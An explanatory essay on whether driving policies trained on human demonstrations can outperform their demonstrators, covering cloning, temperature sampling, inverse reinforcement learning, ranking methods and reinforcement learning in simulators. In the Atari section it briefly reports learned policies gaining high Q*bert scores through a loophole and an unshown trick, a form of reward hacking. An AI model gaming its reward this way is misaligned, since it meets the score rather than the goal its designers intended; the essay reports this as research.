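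Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, compared ways of training the same small network. One version used behaviour cloning. The other drove in a simulator, where at each step it earned

reward = w · exp(−α · δ/κ) + (1 − w) · exp(−β · |difference in speed|)

Here δ is the distance between the simulated car and the human driver's recorded position, and κ is how far the human moved in that step, so the tolerance is greater at higher speeds. The other letters are fixed weights. The second version still learns to drive as the human did, but from wherever its own earlier actions have taken it.

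| Policy | nuPlan score, other cars replay recordings | nuPlan score, other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Small network, closed-loop copying | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Flow Planner, a network six times larger | 90.4 | 83.3 |

The gap between 32 and 87 probably overstates what closed-loop training adds to a modern system. Flow Planner learned from recordings without closed-loop training and came within about three points of the best score. When Canevaro and colleagues applied their training to adapted versions of three other planners, scores rose by only 2% to 7%. The reward also wasn't based purely on imitation. A simulated run ended with a penalty if the car left the road or touched something, which gave the policy a little information about outcomes as well as about how people drive.

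The same comparison showed another probable case of causal confusion. Diffusion Planner, a recent system trained on recordings, scored nearly ten points lower in closed-loop tests when it received extra information about its own car's motion. The small network trained in a loop did better with that information.

Compounding errors are not inevitable, however. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned a simulator's autopilot using about 3.3 hours of driving. The resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, including on routes it had not seen. This evidence is limited, because Kieto watched the drives instead of scoring them and the car was alone on the road. The policy also received the centre line of the lane from the simulator's map, and the car began each recording slightly off-centre, which gave the policy some examples of recovery. Keeping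 to an empty lane is also unusually forgiving, since a car that drifts a little can drift back.

### Choosing the commonest action

A policy doesn't have to act as often in each way as its demonstrators did. Developers usually control this with a number called the temperature, τ. If the policy has learned probability p(a) for action a, it acts with the adjusted probability

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

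At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier actions, without the policy being told which actions are better, and as τ approaches 0 it always takes the likeliest one. If 5% of the recorded responses to the stopped van are late, the policy brakes late 5% of the time at τ = 1, about 0.3% of the time at τ = 0.5, and never when τ is near 0.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. The learned probabilities are the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so each demonstrator effectively splits one vote among the possible actions, and a low temperature makes the policy choose the action with the most votes. Even with a single demonstrator, the policy can do better than the person it learned from. If an expert sometimes acts at random and otherwise acts correctly, the correct action is still the most common, and a policy that always takes it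 will make fewer errors.

How much voting helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, and there are only two possible answers. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong, or all three:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of the error is shared. In 5% of cases all three judges make the same mistake, and in the rest each is independently wrong 5% of the time. Each judge is still wrong almost 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong in

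0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7% of cases. Adding more judges helps only with the independent part. Eleven fully independent judges would give a majority that is wrong about 0.03% of the time, while with the shared error the majority would still be wrong in about 5% of cases, however many judges vote. Among the driver errors sorted earlier, texting is closer to the independent kind, and local customs such as speeding are closer to the shared kind.

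Voting also requires a policy that keeps the options separate. Many driving policies output a single steering angle and are trained to minimise its squared difference from the angle the human driver chose. This pushes them towards the average angle, which can be one that no driver chose. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average angle steers the car straight into it. Policies that give each path a probability avoid this problem because they can choose the most common one.

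### Chess models that beat their players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with ChessFormer, a family of small language models that play chess by predicting the written record of a game, one character at a time. The training data came from Lichess, a free chess site, and contained about a billion games before filtering. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given no board or rules, and they lost any game in which they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Their ratings came from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three levels.

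At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the best players they had learned from. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best players in its data at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the weakest model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time instead of 23%. A weak player may play reasonably for most of the game and then lose a queen by mistake, and different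 players make that mistake in different positions. Driving is similar in that most of the danger lies in a few moments.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve because the players it was trained on made less varied errors. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger groups' moves were less diverse, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. The models were small and weren't given the board position, which may also have kept them from getting much beyond 1500.

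Zhang and colleagues claim only that sampling at low temperatures removes errors, and say their results are not evidence of ideas that a human expert couldn't have had. Removing errors would be enough to correct lapses such as late braking.

### Three ways to beat the group

Majority voting is one of three routes in the taxonomy by Abreu and colleagues, who call it denoising. The other two are selection and generalisation.

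| Route | What the model does | What the data must contain | Possible driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Follows the commonest answer | Demonstrators who face the same situations and make independent errors | Most drivers are watching the road when the van stops |
| Selection | Follows the people who know the subject | People who supply more data where they are better | Mountain drivers supply most of the recordings in snow |
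| Generalisation | Combines knowledge that no one person had | Pieces with a common structure, and enough examples of combining them | One driver knows about ice and another about trams, and the car meets both |

Abreu and colleagues tested the routes in a fictional world of people, places and facts. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained language models on what the experts wrote. To test denoising, they gave each expert only 20% of the facts and made the experts' errors independent. With 100 such experts and a temperature of zero, the model got more than 80% of the facts right. At a temperature of 1, it scored only about as well as a single expert.

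Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share the same misconceptions. Selection can work even then. In their experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy came close to 100%, but it fell when experts wrote more often about subjects they didn't understand.

Generalisation was much harder. The model had to answer questions that required two facts known to different experts, such as the birthplace of the person who founded a certain company. It got 34% right, against 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the training data in various ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Every fact in this test was either true or false, so we can learn little from it about how often real driving data meets these conditions.

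### Clinicians, students and eye doctors

Psychologists knew decades before language models that a copy can outperform the person copied. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality test scores to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas had an average correlation of 0.31 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians.

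Robyn Dawes found the same for university admissions in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971). The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with how faculty later rated the students. A linear model trained only to predict the committee's ratings achieved 0.25, a small improvement on a poor prediction.

The lens model equation, a standard tool in research on judgment, explains how this is possible:

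judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them, so it measures how consistently the judge follows that formula. Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and G measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with the best one. The accuracy of the judge's formula is G·Rₑ. If the judge's departures from the formula are noise, C is zero and the judge's accuracy is Rₛ times the formula's. For example, if Rₛ is 0.8 and the formula's accuracy is 0.5, the judge's accuracy is 0.4.

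The judge can still predict better than the model if the departures contain real insight, which makes C positive. A driver who slows down after seeing a ball roll into the road departs from the usual pattern for good reason, but a crude model would treat this as noise. In practice, such insight has rarely been enough for judges to outperform their models. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008) combined results from 249 task settings reported in 86 articles, and on average the models predicted better than the people they were modelled on.

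Much of the advantage seems to come from consistency alone. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported that formulas that weighted every score equally did even better, with correlations of 0.34 for the diagnoses and 0.48 for the admissions. People had mostly known which facts mattered and in which direction, but they combined them inconsistently.

Neural networks can also learn from labels that are mostly wrong. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after deliberately corrupting the training labels.

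| Share of training labels that were wrong | Network's error rate on new digits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The result in the last row is possible because the right label was still the most common one. Among pictures of a seven, 20% were labelled correctly, while the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, so each wrong digit appeared on only about 9%. Guan and colleagues state that the teacher's errors have to be random for this to work. If people had mislabelled half the sevens as ones and another tenth as nines, the network would have learned to call sevens ones.

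Real experts are somewhere in between. Guan and colleagues worked with photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again repeated the earlier grade 71% of the time. That doctors often disagreed with their own earlier grades suggests idiosyncratic error, which a network can average away. Guan and colleagues got better results when the network predicted each of 31 doctors separately and then learned how much weight to give each one. They needed a better standard than the ordinary labels to measure the results, so three retinal specialists discussed the disputed test images until they agreed, although this would not have revealed errors that all three shared.

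### When most drivers make the same mistake

Majority voting makes errors more frequent when the majority is wrong. Suppose 70% of drivers roll slowly through a certain stop sign and 30% stop. A policy that copies them at a temperature (τ) of 1 rolls through 70% of the time. It rolls through 84% of the time at τ = 0.5, about 97% at τ = 0.25, and almost every time as τ approaches zero. Lowering the temperature, which eliminated late braking, here makes the policy less law-abiding than the average driver it copies. A vote among three independent drivers has a milder effect, with the majority choosing to roll through 78% of the time.

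Choosing the most common action also discards good habits that only a minority of drivers have. If one driver in five slows down beside a parked bus in case a child runs out, a policy at a low temperature almost never slows down there. Whether the policy is safer overall depends on how much harm comes from lapses and how much from habits that most drivers share, which no one has yet measured.

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs, though probably not because they had copied human drivers. In early 2022 the company recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. Tesla's recall report to NHTSA describes a feature that let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The feature worked only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had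 a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Tesla reported no crashes from the feature and disabled it with a software update.

Such precise conditions suggest that engineers wrote the rule by hand. People often roll through empty junctions, and the engineers apparently decided that the car should too. Engineers can therefore program a common human habit into a car without any machine learning.

In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson describes Tesla's software before version 12 as hundreds of thousands of lines of code with rules such as stopping at a red light. Version 12 replaced the rules that planned the car's path with a neural network trained on video from customers' cars. Isaacson asks whether such a network could only be as good as the average driver. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, answered that Tesla used only clips in which people had handled the situation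 well. Human reviewers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Filtering like this should remove many lapses, and it changes which action is most common in the data. It won't remove a shared habit unless the reviewers mark it down, and many Uber passengers would give five stars to a driver who rolled gently through an empty junction. Correcting the habit would also be harder than it was in 2022, when Tesla could switch off a single feature. With a learned policy, the company would need either to find enough clips of drivers who stop completely, retrain the network, and test whether the car now stops, or to add a written rule on top of the network.

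## Can a learner work out what imperfect drivers intended and do it better?

A driver who brakes late for a stopped van is still trying not to hit it. A learner that worked out this goal could brake sooner than the driver. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from recorded behaviour, then searches for the behaviour that best achieves it. If it works, the ceiling argument's Target premise, that a system learns only what people did, is false.

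### From behaviour to goals

The usual version assumes that drivers try to keep down a weighted sum of things they dislike:

cost of a drive = Σₖ wₖ fₖ

Each feature fₖ is a measurable quantity, such as minutes of travel, hard braking or seconds spent close behind another car. The weight wₖ is how much the driver minds it. The learner is given the features and searches for weights that give the recorded drives a lower weighted total than the alternatives. A planner then finds the drive with the lowest total under those weights.

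Recordings alone leave the weights very uncertain. For example, if every weight is zero, every drive has zero cost, so any recording looks optimal. One early remedy was to find a policy whose features match the demonstrators' averages. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a policy has the same expected cost as the average demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. This method therefore guarantees only average driving.

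To improve on the demonstrators, the learner has to treat some of their actions as mistakes. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an action with probability proportional to exp(V), where V is how well the action serves their goal. If 95 drivers in 100 brake promptly and 5 brake late, then under this assumption V is higher for prompt braking by log(95/5), or about 2.9. The improved policy chooses the action with the highest V, so it always brakes promptly.

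For a single repeated choice, this only picks the most common action, so it keeps shared errors, as a low temperature does. It can do more when the weights carry over to situations that nobody recorded, or when the planner balances the features better than any driver did.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that success depends on how the learner models mistakes. He sets aside the practical difficulties by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even then, he considers finding any reasonable approximation to what that person wants a wide-open problem.

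Predicting drivers more accurately isn't enough to drive better than they do. A perfect model of a driver also predicts the late braking, and acting on those predictions leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the driver, a system needs an account of which parts of the behaviour were errors. We can't test that account by how well it predicts, because the behaviour is the same whichever parts we call errors. Christiano adds that existing accounts are crude. Most treat people as rational agents with some random noise.

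He concedes that a simple model of errors can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another. This seems right for lapses. We don't need a theory of human irrationality to see that a driver who hit the van while reading a message didn't mean to. It is less clear for habits such as speeding and following too closely, because drivers may be getting what they want.

### Does a tailgater want speed or misjudge distance?

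Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a goal R and a planner p, which stands for all the skill and bias that turns the goal into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The learner observes only the driver's behaviour, π, and has to infer the driver's goal, R. But any behaviour is consistent with any goal under some planner, meaning a rule that turns goals into behaviour. This is because a planner can produce π regardless of the goal.

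Suppose a driver on a motorway at 60 miles an hour always stays one second, or 88 feet, behind the car in front. There are at least four possible explanations for this behaviour.

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner | What a more competent driver would do |
|---|---|---|
| Get there fast and accept a one-second gap | Judges distance correctly | Keep a one-second gap |
| Keep a two-second gap | Sees gaps as twice their real length | Keep a two-second gap |
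| None | Stays one second behind whatever the goal | Anything at all |
| The reverse of whatever the driver really wants | Always picks the worst action for the goal | Possibly crash on purpose |

The choice between the first two matters for safety. Suppose two cars are travelling at 60 mph when the one in front brakes hard. Both can brake equally hard, but the follower takes a second and a half to react and covers 132 feet before braking. A one-second gap therefore ends in a collision, while a two-second gap leaves 44 feet to spare.

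Each new observation of the driver helps us infer the goal only if we make a further assumption. If the gap shrinks whenever the driver is late for work, that suggests impatience only if we assume that being late doesn't also make people worse at judging distance. Asking the driver helps only if we assume that drivers know and admit why they tailgate.

The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule them out either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together. The absurd pairs are among the simplest because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the true goal and its opposite are about equally simple. The result depends on using a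 reasonable programming language, and their argument that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is informal.

People often agree about each other's goals and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. A learner needs such assumptions too, and one option is to model how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again, so even a failed attempt is evidence of what someone was trying to do. Other methods make fewer assumptions about the human mind and more about the task.

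### Saying which things are bad

In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire assumed that the designer knows the sign of every weight in the reward. The designer says that travel time, hard braking and close following are all bad, but not how bad. A designer who also chose the sizes of the weights would have written the whole reward by hand.

The signs are enough for a guarantee. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, state the aim as

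average fₖ of the policy ≤ average fₖ of the demonstrators, for every k

with a strict improvement on at least one feature. A policy that achieves this costs no more than the average demonstrator under any weights with the right signs. Syed and Schapire's method looks for the policy that gains the most when the weights are as unfavourable to it as possible.

This avoids having to work out why the tailgater follows closely, because the designer has declared close following bad whatever the driver thinks. But it doesn't settle how much time a longer gap is worth. Lengthening the gap from one second to two makes the car arrive a second later, so a policy that has to match the driver on both features must save that second somewhere else. The policy is also compared with the average demonstrator, which is a low standard when some demonstrators are bad.

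### Learning from rankings

Rankings give the learner examples of worse and better behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A demonstration's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise that reward. The assumptions are that someone can rank the demonstrations and that whatever separates bad from mediocre also separates mediocre from good.

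Later that year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a human ranking. Its method, D-REX, trains a model to imitate the demonstrator, then makes the model act at random for varying fractions of the time. It assumes that more randomness makes performance steadily worse, so it ranks the model's attempts from least to most random.

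Both teams tested their methods on Atari video games, with demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX score | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro (car racing) | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
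| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots, where it improved on the best demonstration by 77% and 418%. In Q*bert, T-REX's policy got its very high score by making an enemy jump off the edge over and over, which no demonstration had shown, and D-REX's policy got its score by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. A car that scored well by doing something no driver had done would need a lot of testing.

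T-REX had more trouble learning from people than from programs. It beat the best human in three of five games when trained on recordings of human novices, correctly ranked by game score. Paid online workers also ranked the programs' demonstrations, and they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. Trained on their rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

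The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

best possible score − demonstrator's score > s + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here s measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the ideal, e is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment, and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the demonstrator must score at least 2 points below the best possible score for the guarantee to apply. Bad demonstrators fall well short of the best score, but human drivers may not, since the average car is in a police-reported crash only about once in 300,000 miles. The learned reward would then have to be very accurate.

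Adding noise also does little to reveal shared errors. D-REX treats whatever is more common in the noise-free driving as probably good. From random steering and braking, it would correctly learn that swerving and hitting things are bad. But if the cloned driver rolls smoothly through every stop sign, that behaviour is part of the noise-free driving, so the learned reward is likely to favour it.

### Beating every driver by a margin

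Ziebart and colleagues kept the assumption of known signs but aimed to beat every demonstration, instead of the average one, on every feature. This is often impossible, so they measure how far a policy falls short. Memarrast and colleagues write this shortfall, called the subdominance, as

subdominance = Σₖ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(policy) − fₖ(demonstration)) + 1)

Each term is a hinge function. It is zero once the policy beats the demonstration on that feature by a margin of 1/αₖ, and otherwise it grows linearly with the shortfall from that margin. Training chooses the α values as well as the policy.

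Suppose the features are minutes and hard brakes, both with α = 1, and the policy takes 20 minutes with one hard brake. For a careless driver who took 22 minutes with four hard brakes, both terms are zero, so this driver no longer affects training. For a better driver who took 19 minutes with one hard brake, the terms are 2 and 1, and training concentrates on catching up with that driver. Bad demonstrations therefore stop affecting training without anyone having to label them.

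A policy that does at least as well as a demonstration on every feature is at least as good overall, even if drivers weight the features differently. The learner therefore doesn't need to know whether a particular tailgater values speed. This guarantee covers only the features the designer lists. If the designer leaves out following distance, a policy could beat every driver on the listed features while driving closer to other cars than any of them.

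Three of the four authors worked at Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company, but they tested the method on moving a computer cursor to a target. Twenty people each did this 300 times. The learned policy beat 78% of unseen human attempts on every feature at once, compared with 50% for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Memarrast and colleagues later applied subdominance to decisions that must be both accurate and fair. Their simulated decision-makers became much easier to beat as their random errors increased.

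Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) weakened the assumption about people further in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They suppose that demonstrators do something they find acceptable, without getting close to the best possible. When the demonstrations came from partly trained programs, the version of their method that practises in the simulator beat the demonstrators' average on all five tasks. T-REX beat that average on three. On one of the other two, a walking robot, it scored 20 against the demonstrators' 891.

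They also recorded people landing a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The human landings averaged 173 points, and the best scored 303. The same version of the method averaged 193, while every competing method scored below zero, including T-REX at −569. Four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6, so its success depended heavily on the version used. Even the winning version beat the human average by only 20 points and fell 110 points short of the best human landing.

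### Correcting late takeovers

Some cars already on the road can record what happens when driver-assistance software gets into trouble and the driver takes over late. Copying these takeovers would teach the software to respond just as late. Some takeovers are also unnecessary, and copying those would discourage good driving.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Its four-step method is based on the assumption that the right response is often the driver's own correction, made earlier.

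1. Move each human correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds.
2. Add the software's own 32 planned paths and random variations on them, in case the takeover was unnecessary or the earlier correction would leave the road.
3. Train a network to score all these paths. It learns to favour paths close to those that were actually driven, but to mark down the driving in the six seconds before a takeover.
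4. Where another path scores clearly higher than the recorded one in those six seconds, train the software on that path instead.

The last step replaced about a third of the recorded paths in the six-second windows. The researchers then tested the software in closed loop on difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A run succeeded if the software produced a valid path and hit no vehicle, person, obstacle or kerb.

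| Scene | Number | Deployed software | After copying takeovers | After refining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Meeting an oncoming car | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

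Copying the takeovers cut failures from 171 to 145, and refining them cut failures to 108. Copying made the software slightly worse in two kinds of scene, by five runs in one and one run in the other. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The deployed software braked too gently and hit the pedestrian, while the refined software braked earlier and harder and nearly stopped.

The timing of the corrections seems to have mattered a lot. The success rate was about 75% with only the half-second shift, hardly better than plain copying. It was 76% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81% with all five shifts. The driver in the phone case makes this kind of timing error, doing the right thing a second and a half too late.

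These results compare the software with its earlier version, not with the people who took over, so they don't show that it surpassed those people. In the simulation, other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, whereas real drivers might have made room for it or got in its way.

### Keeping only the best driving

A developer could avoid inferring drivers' goals by discarding bad driving before training, as Tesla's reviewers did, or by keeping only stretches of alert, sober driving, known in naturalistic studies as model driving. Either way, the habits that drivers share would largely remain.

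Ziebart and colleagues tested filtering in the cursor task, using the time each attempt took as a sign of quality. Dropping the slowest attempts raised the share of unseen attempts that the standard method beat from 50% to 72% at best. Most of the gain came from removing the very worst attempts. Filtering gradually harmed the subdominance method, which already ignored bad attempts, because it removed useful ones. Driving has no single measure of quality this convenient, since a fast trip may be skilful or reckless.

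Filtering can also remove the situations where a car most needs examples. Suppose 3,000 of a company's 10 million clips show unusual and difficult scenes. That is 0.03%, about the share that Xu and colleagues found in their driving logs. If reviewers keep only the smoothest 10% of clips, perhaps 1% of the difficult scenes will remain, because these scenes involve hard braking and swerving even when the driver handles them well. The company would then have a million clips with only 30 difficult scenes, or 0.003%.

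Reviewers could instead compare each clip with others from similar situations, but the rarest situations may have few clips and no good ones. Filtering also tends to discard recoveries from mistakes, which a cloned policy needs once it drifts from the recordings. As the T-REX paper argues, poor demonstrations also cover more situations and teach a learner what to avoid.

An alternative is to keep all the data and estimate how good each demonstrator is. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions. Suppose Ann drives well 90% of the time and Bob 10%, and they supply equal amounts of data. Then 90% of the good actions come from Ann, so a network that learns to guess who was driving also learns to tell good actions from bad ones. In simulated control tasks, this method worked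 about as well as training on the good demonstrations alone, even when every demonstrator acted well only 5% to 15% of the time.

The network still can't determine which kind is good, because the recordings would look the same if Bob were the expert. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goal. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about at least one action. Their method also requires demonstrators to differ. If Ann and Bob tailgate equally often, knowing who was driving doesn't help identify tailgating as a mistake.

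## Does training on outcomes remove the ceiling?

A self-driving car can learn in a simulator that tailgating is dangerous, even if every recorded driver tailgates. When the simulated car in front brakes hard, the tailgating car hits it, and training then makes tailgating less likely. No human has to demonstrate or approve a longer gap. If a car can learn from collisions this way, the ceiling argument rests on a false assumption, that everything the car knows about safety comes from human driving or human ratings.

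### What happened in Go

Silver and Sutton argue that human judgment holds back systems trained on it. A system rewarded for the consequences of its actions can discover strategies that human raters would have marked down.

The clearest precedent is AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go. Silver led the project at the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that some commentators thought was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

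AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It was given only the rules and started with random moves, yet after three days of self-play it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played Go worse.

Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who has won and a simulated board is exactly like a real one. By contrast, a driving simulator only approximates traffic, and no rule sets how many minutes of delay a slightly lower risk of collision is worth.

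### Trial and error in a simulator

Most developers of driving policies start with human examples, as AlphaGo's developers did. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a method that begins with behaviour cloning and then uses reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle.

1. The policy drives in a simulator and sometimes tries actions other than its likeliest one.
2. A reward function scores what happens, for example with a large penalty for a collision.
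3. The training program compares the total reward that followed each action with the total it expected from that situation.
4. Actions that did better than expected become more likely, and the rest become less likely.
5. The updated policy drives again, with extra practice in scenes it handled badly.

The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, as before, discounts later rewards. *DriveZero* (2026), a report on a planner from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses γ = 0.99 with five decisions a second. A collision five seconds away then counts 78% as much as an immediate one. The penalty therefore reaches back to the decision that caused the crash, such as closing the gap too far several seconds earlier.

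Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, use a simple version of the comparison in step 3. They simulate a group of paths from the same starting point and calculate an advantage for each:

advantage = (path's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If four paths receive rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The two best paths have an advantage of 0.8, the third has zero, and the one that crashed has −1.6, so training makes the crash much less likely.

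Suppose a cloned policy brakes late for 5% of stopped vans. In a thousand simulated approaches it brakes late about 50 times, and some of those runs end in a collision. Training on these outcomes makes late braking rarer, as sampling at a low temperature would. But trial and error can also correct a habit that every driver shares, which a low temperature can't. If all the recorded drivers stay one second behind the car in front, random variation in the policy's driving will occasionally produce a longer gap. Training can make longer gaps more common if the simulated cars in front sometimes brake hard.

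In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of real urban driving data and grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. This shows that training on outcomes helped, but not whether the policy drove better than people.

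Lian and colleagues argue that doing reinforcement learning after imitation can also cause problems, because the policy may stay too close to the cloned one, or may drift and end up worse. They train the two in parallel instead. One branch copies human paths, while the other searches for improvements by steering left or right, speeding up or slowing down. On the same base planner, their method scored 89.7 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, compared with 87.9 for imitation followed by reinforcement learning and 84.0 for imitation alone.

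### Self-play on the road

In most simulators, the other cars follow recordings or simple rules. In self-play, copies of the policy drive those cars, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. The copies cut in, hesitate and collide, which produces many dangerous situations that are rare in recordings of ordinary driving.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train a planner that drives from camera images. Reinforcement learning needs too many attempts to train a large vision network directly, so they split the training into three stages.

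1. A small network reads the exact position of every road user and learns by reinforcement learning, with copies of itself in the other cars.
2. A larger network drives all the cars using simple computer-generated images. The small network shows it what to do in each situation it reaches, as the expert does in DAgger.
3. The researchers adapt the larger network's vision to real camera images and leave its planning unchanged.

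They compared the result with DrivoR, a planner from *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) that has the same design and was trained on human paths. Both planners propose 64 paths and pick the one with the highest predicted NAVSIM score. They tested both in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets in photographic detail. Its score combines how much of the route the car completes with how well it drives.

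The self-play planner scored 38.5 on average and DrivoR 35.7. In runs that ended in a collision, the self-play planner's average speed at impact was 1.95 metres per second (4.4 miles an hour), and DrivoR's was 5.27 metres per second (11.8 miles an hour). A car at the higher speed carries about seven times as much energy. These speeds don't measure how often each planner collided.

DrivoR outscored the self-play planner 32.5 to 21.6 in the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash. Rowe and colleagues watched these runs and found that DrivoR tended to drive fast and sometimes outran the hostile cars, while the self-play planner gave way and often got stuck. The benchmark therefore gave the higher score to what was probably the more dangerous way to drive.

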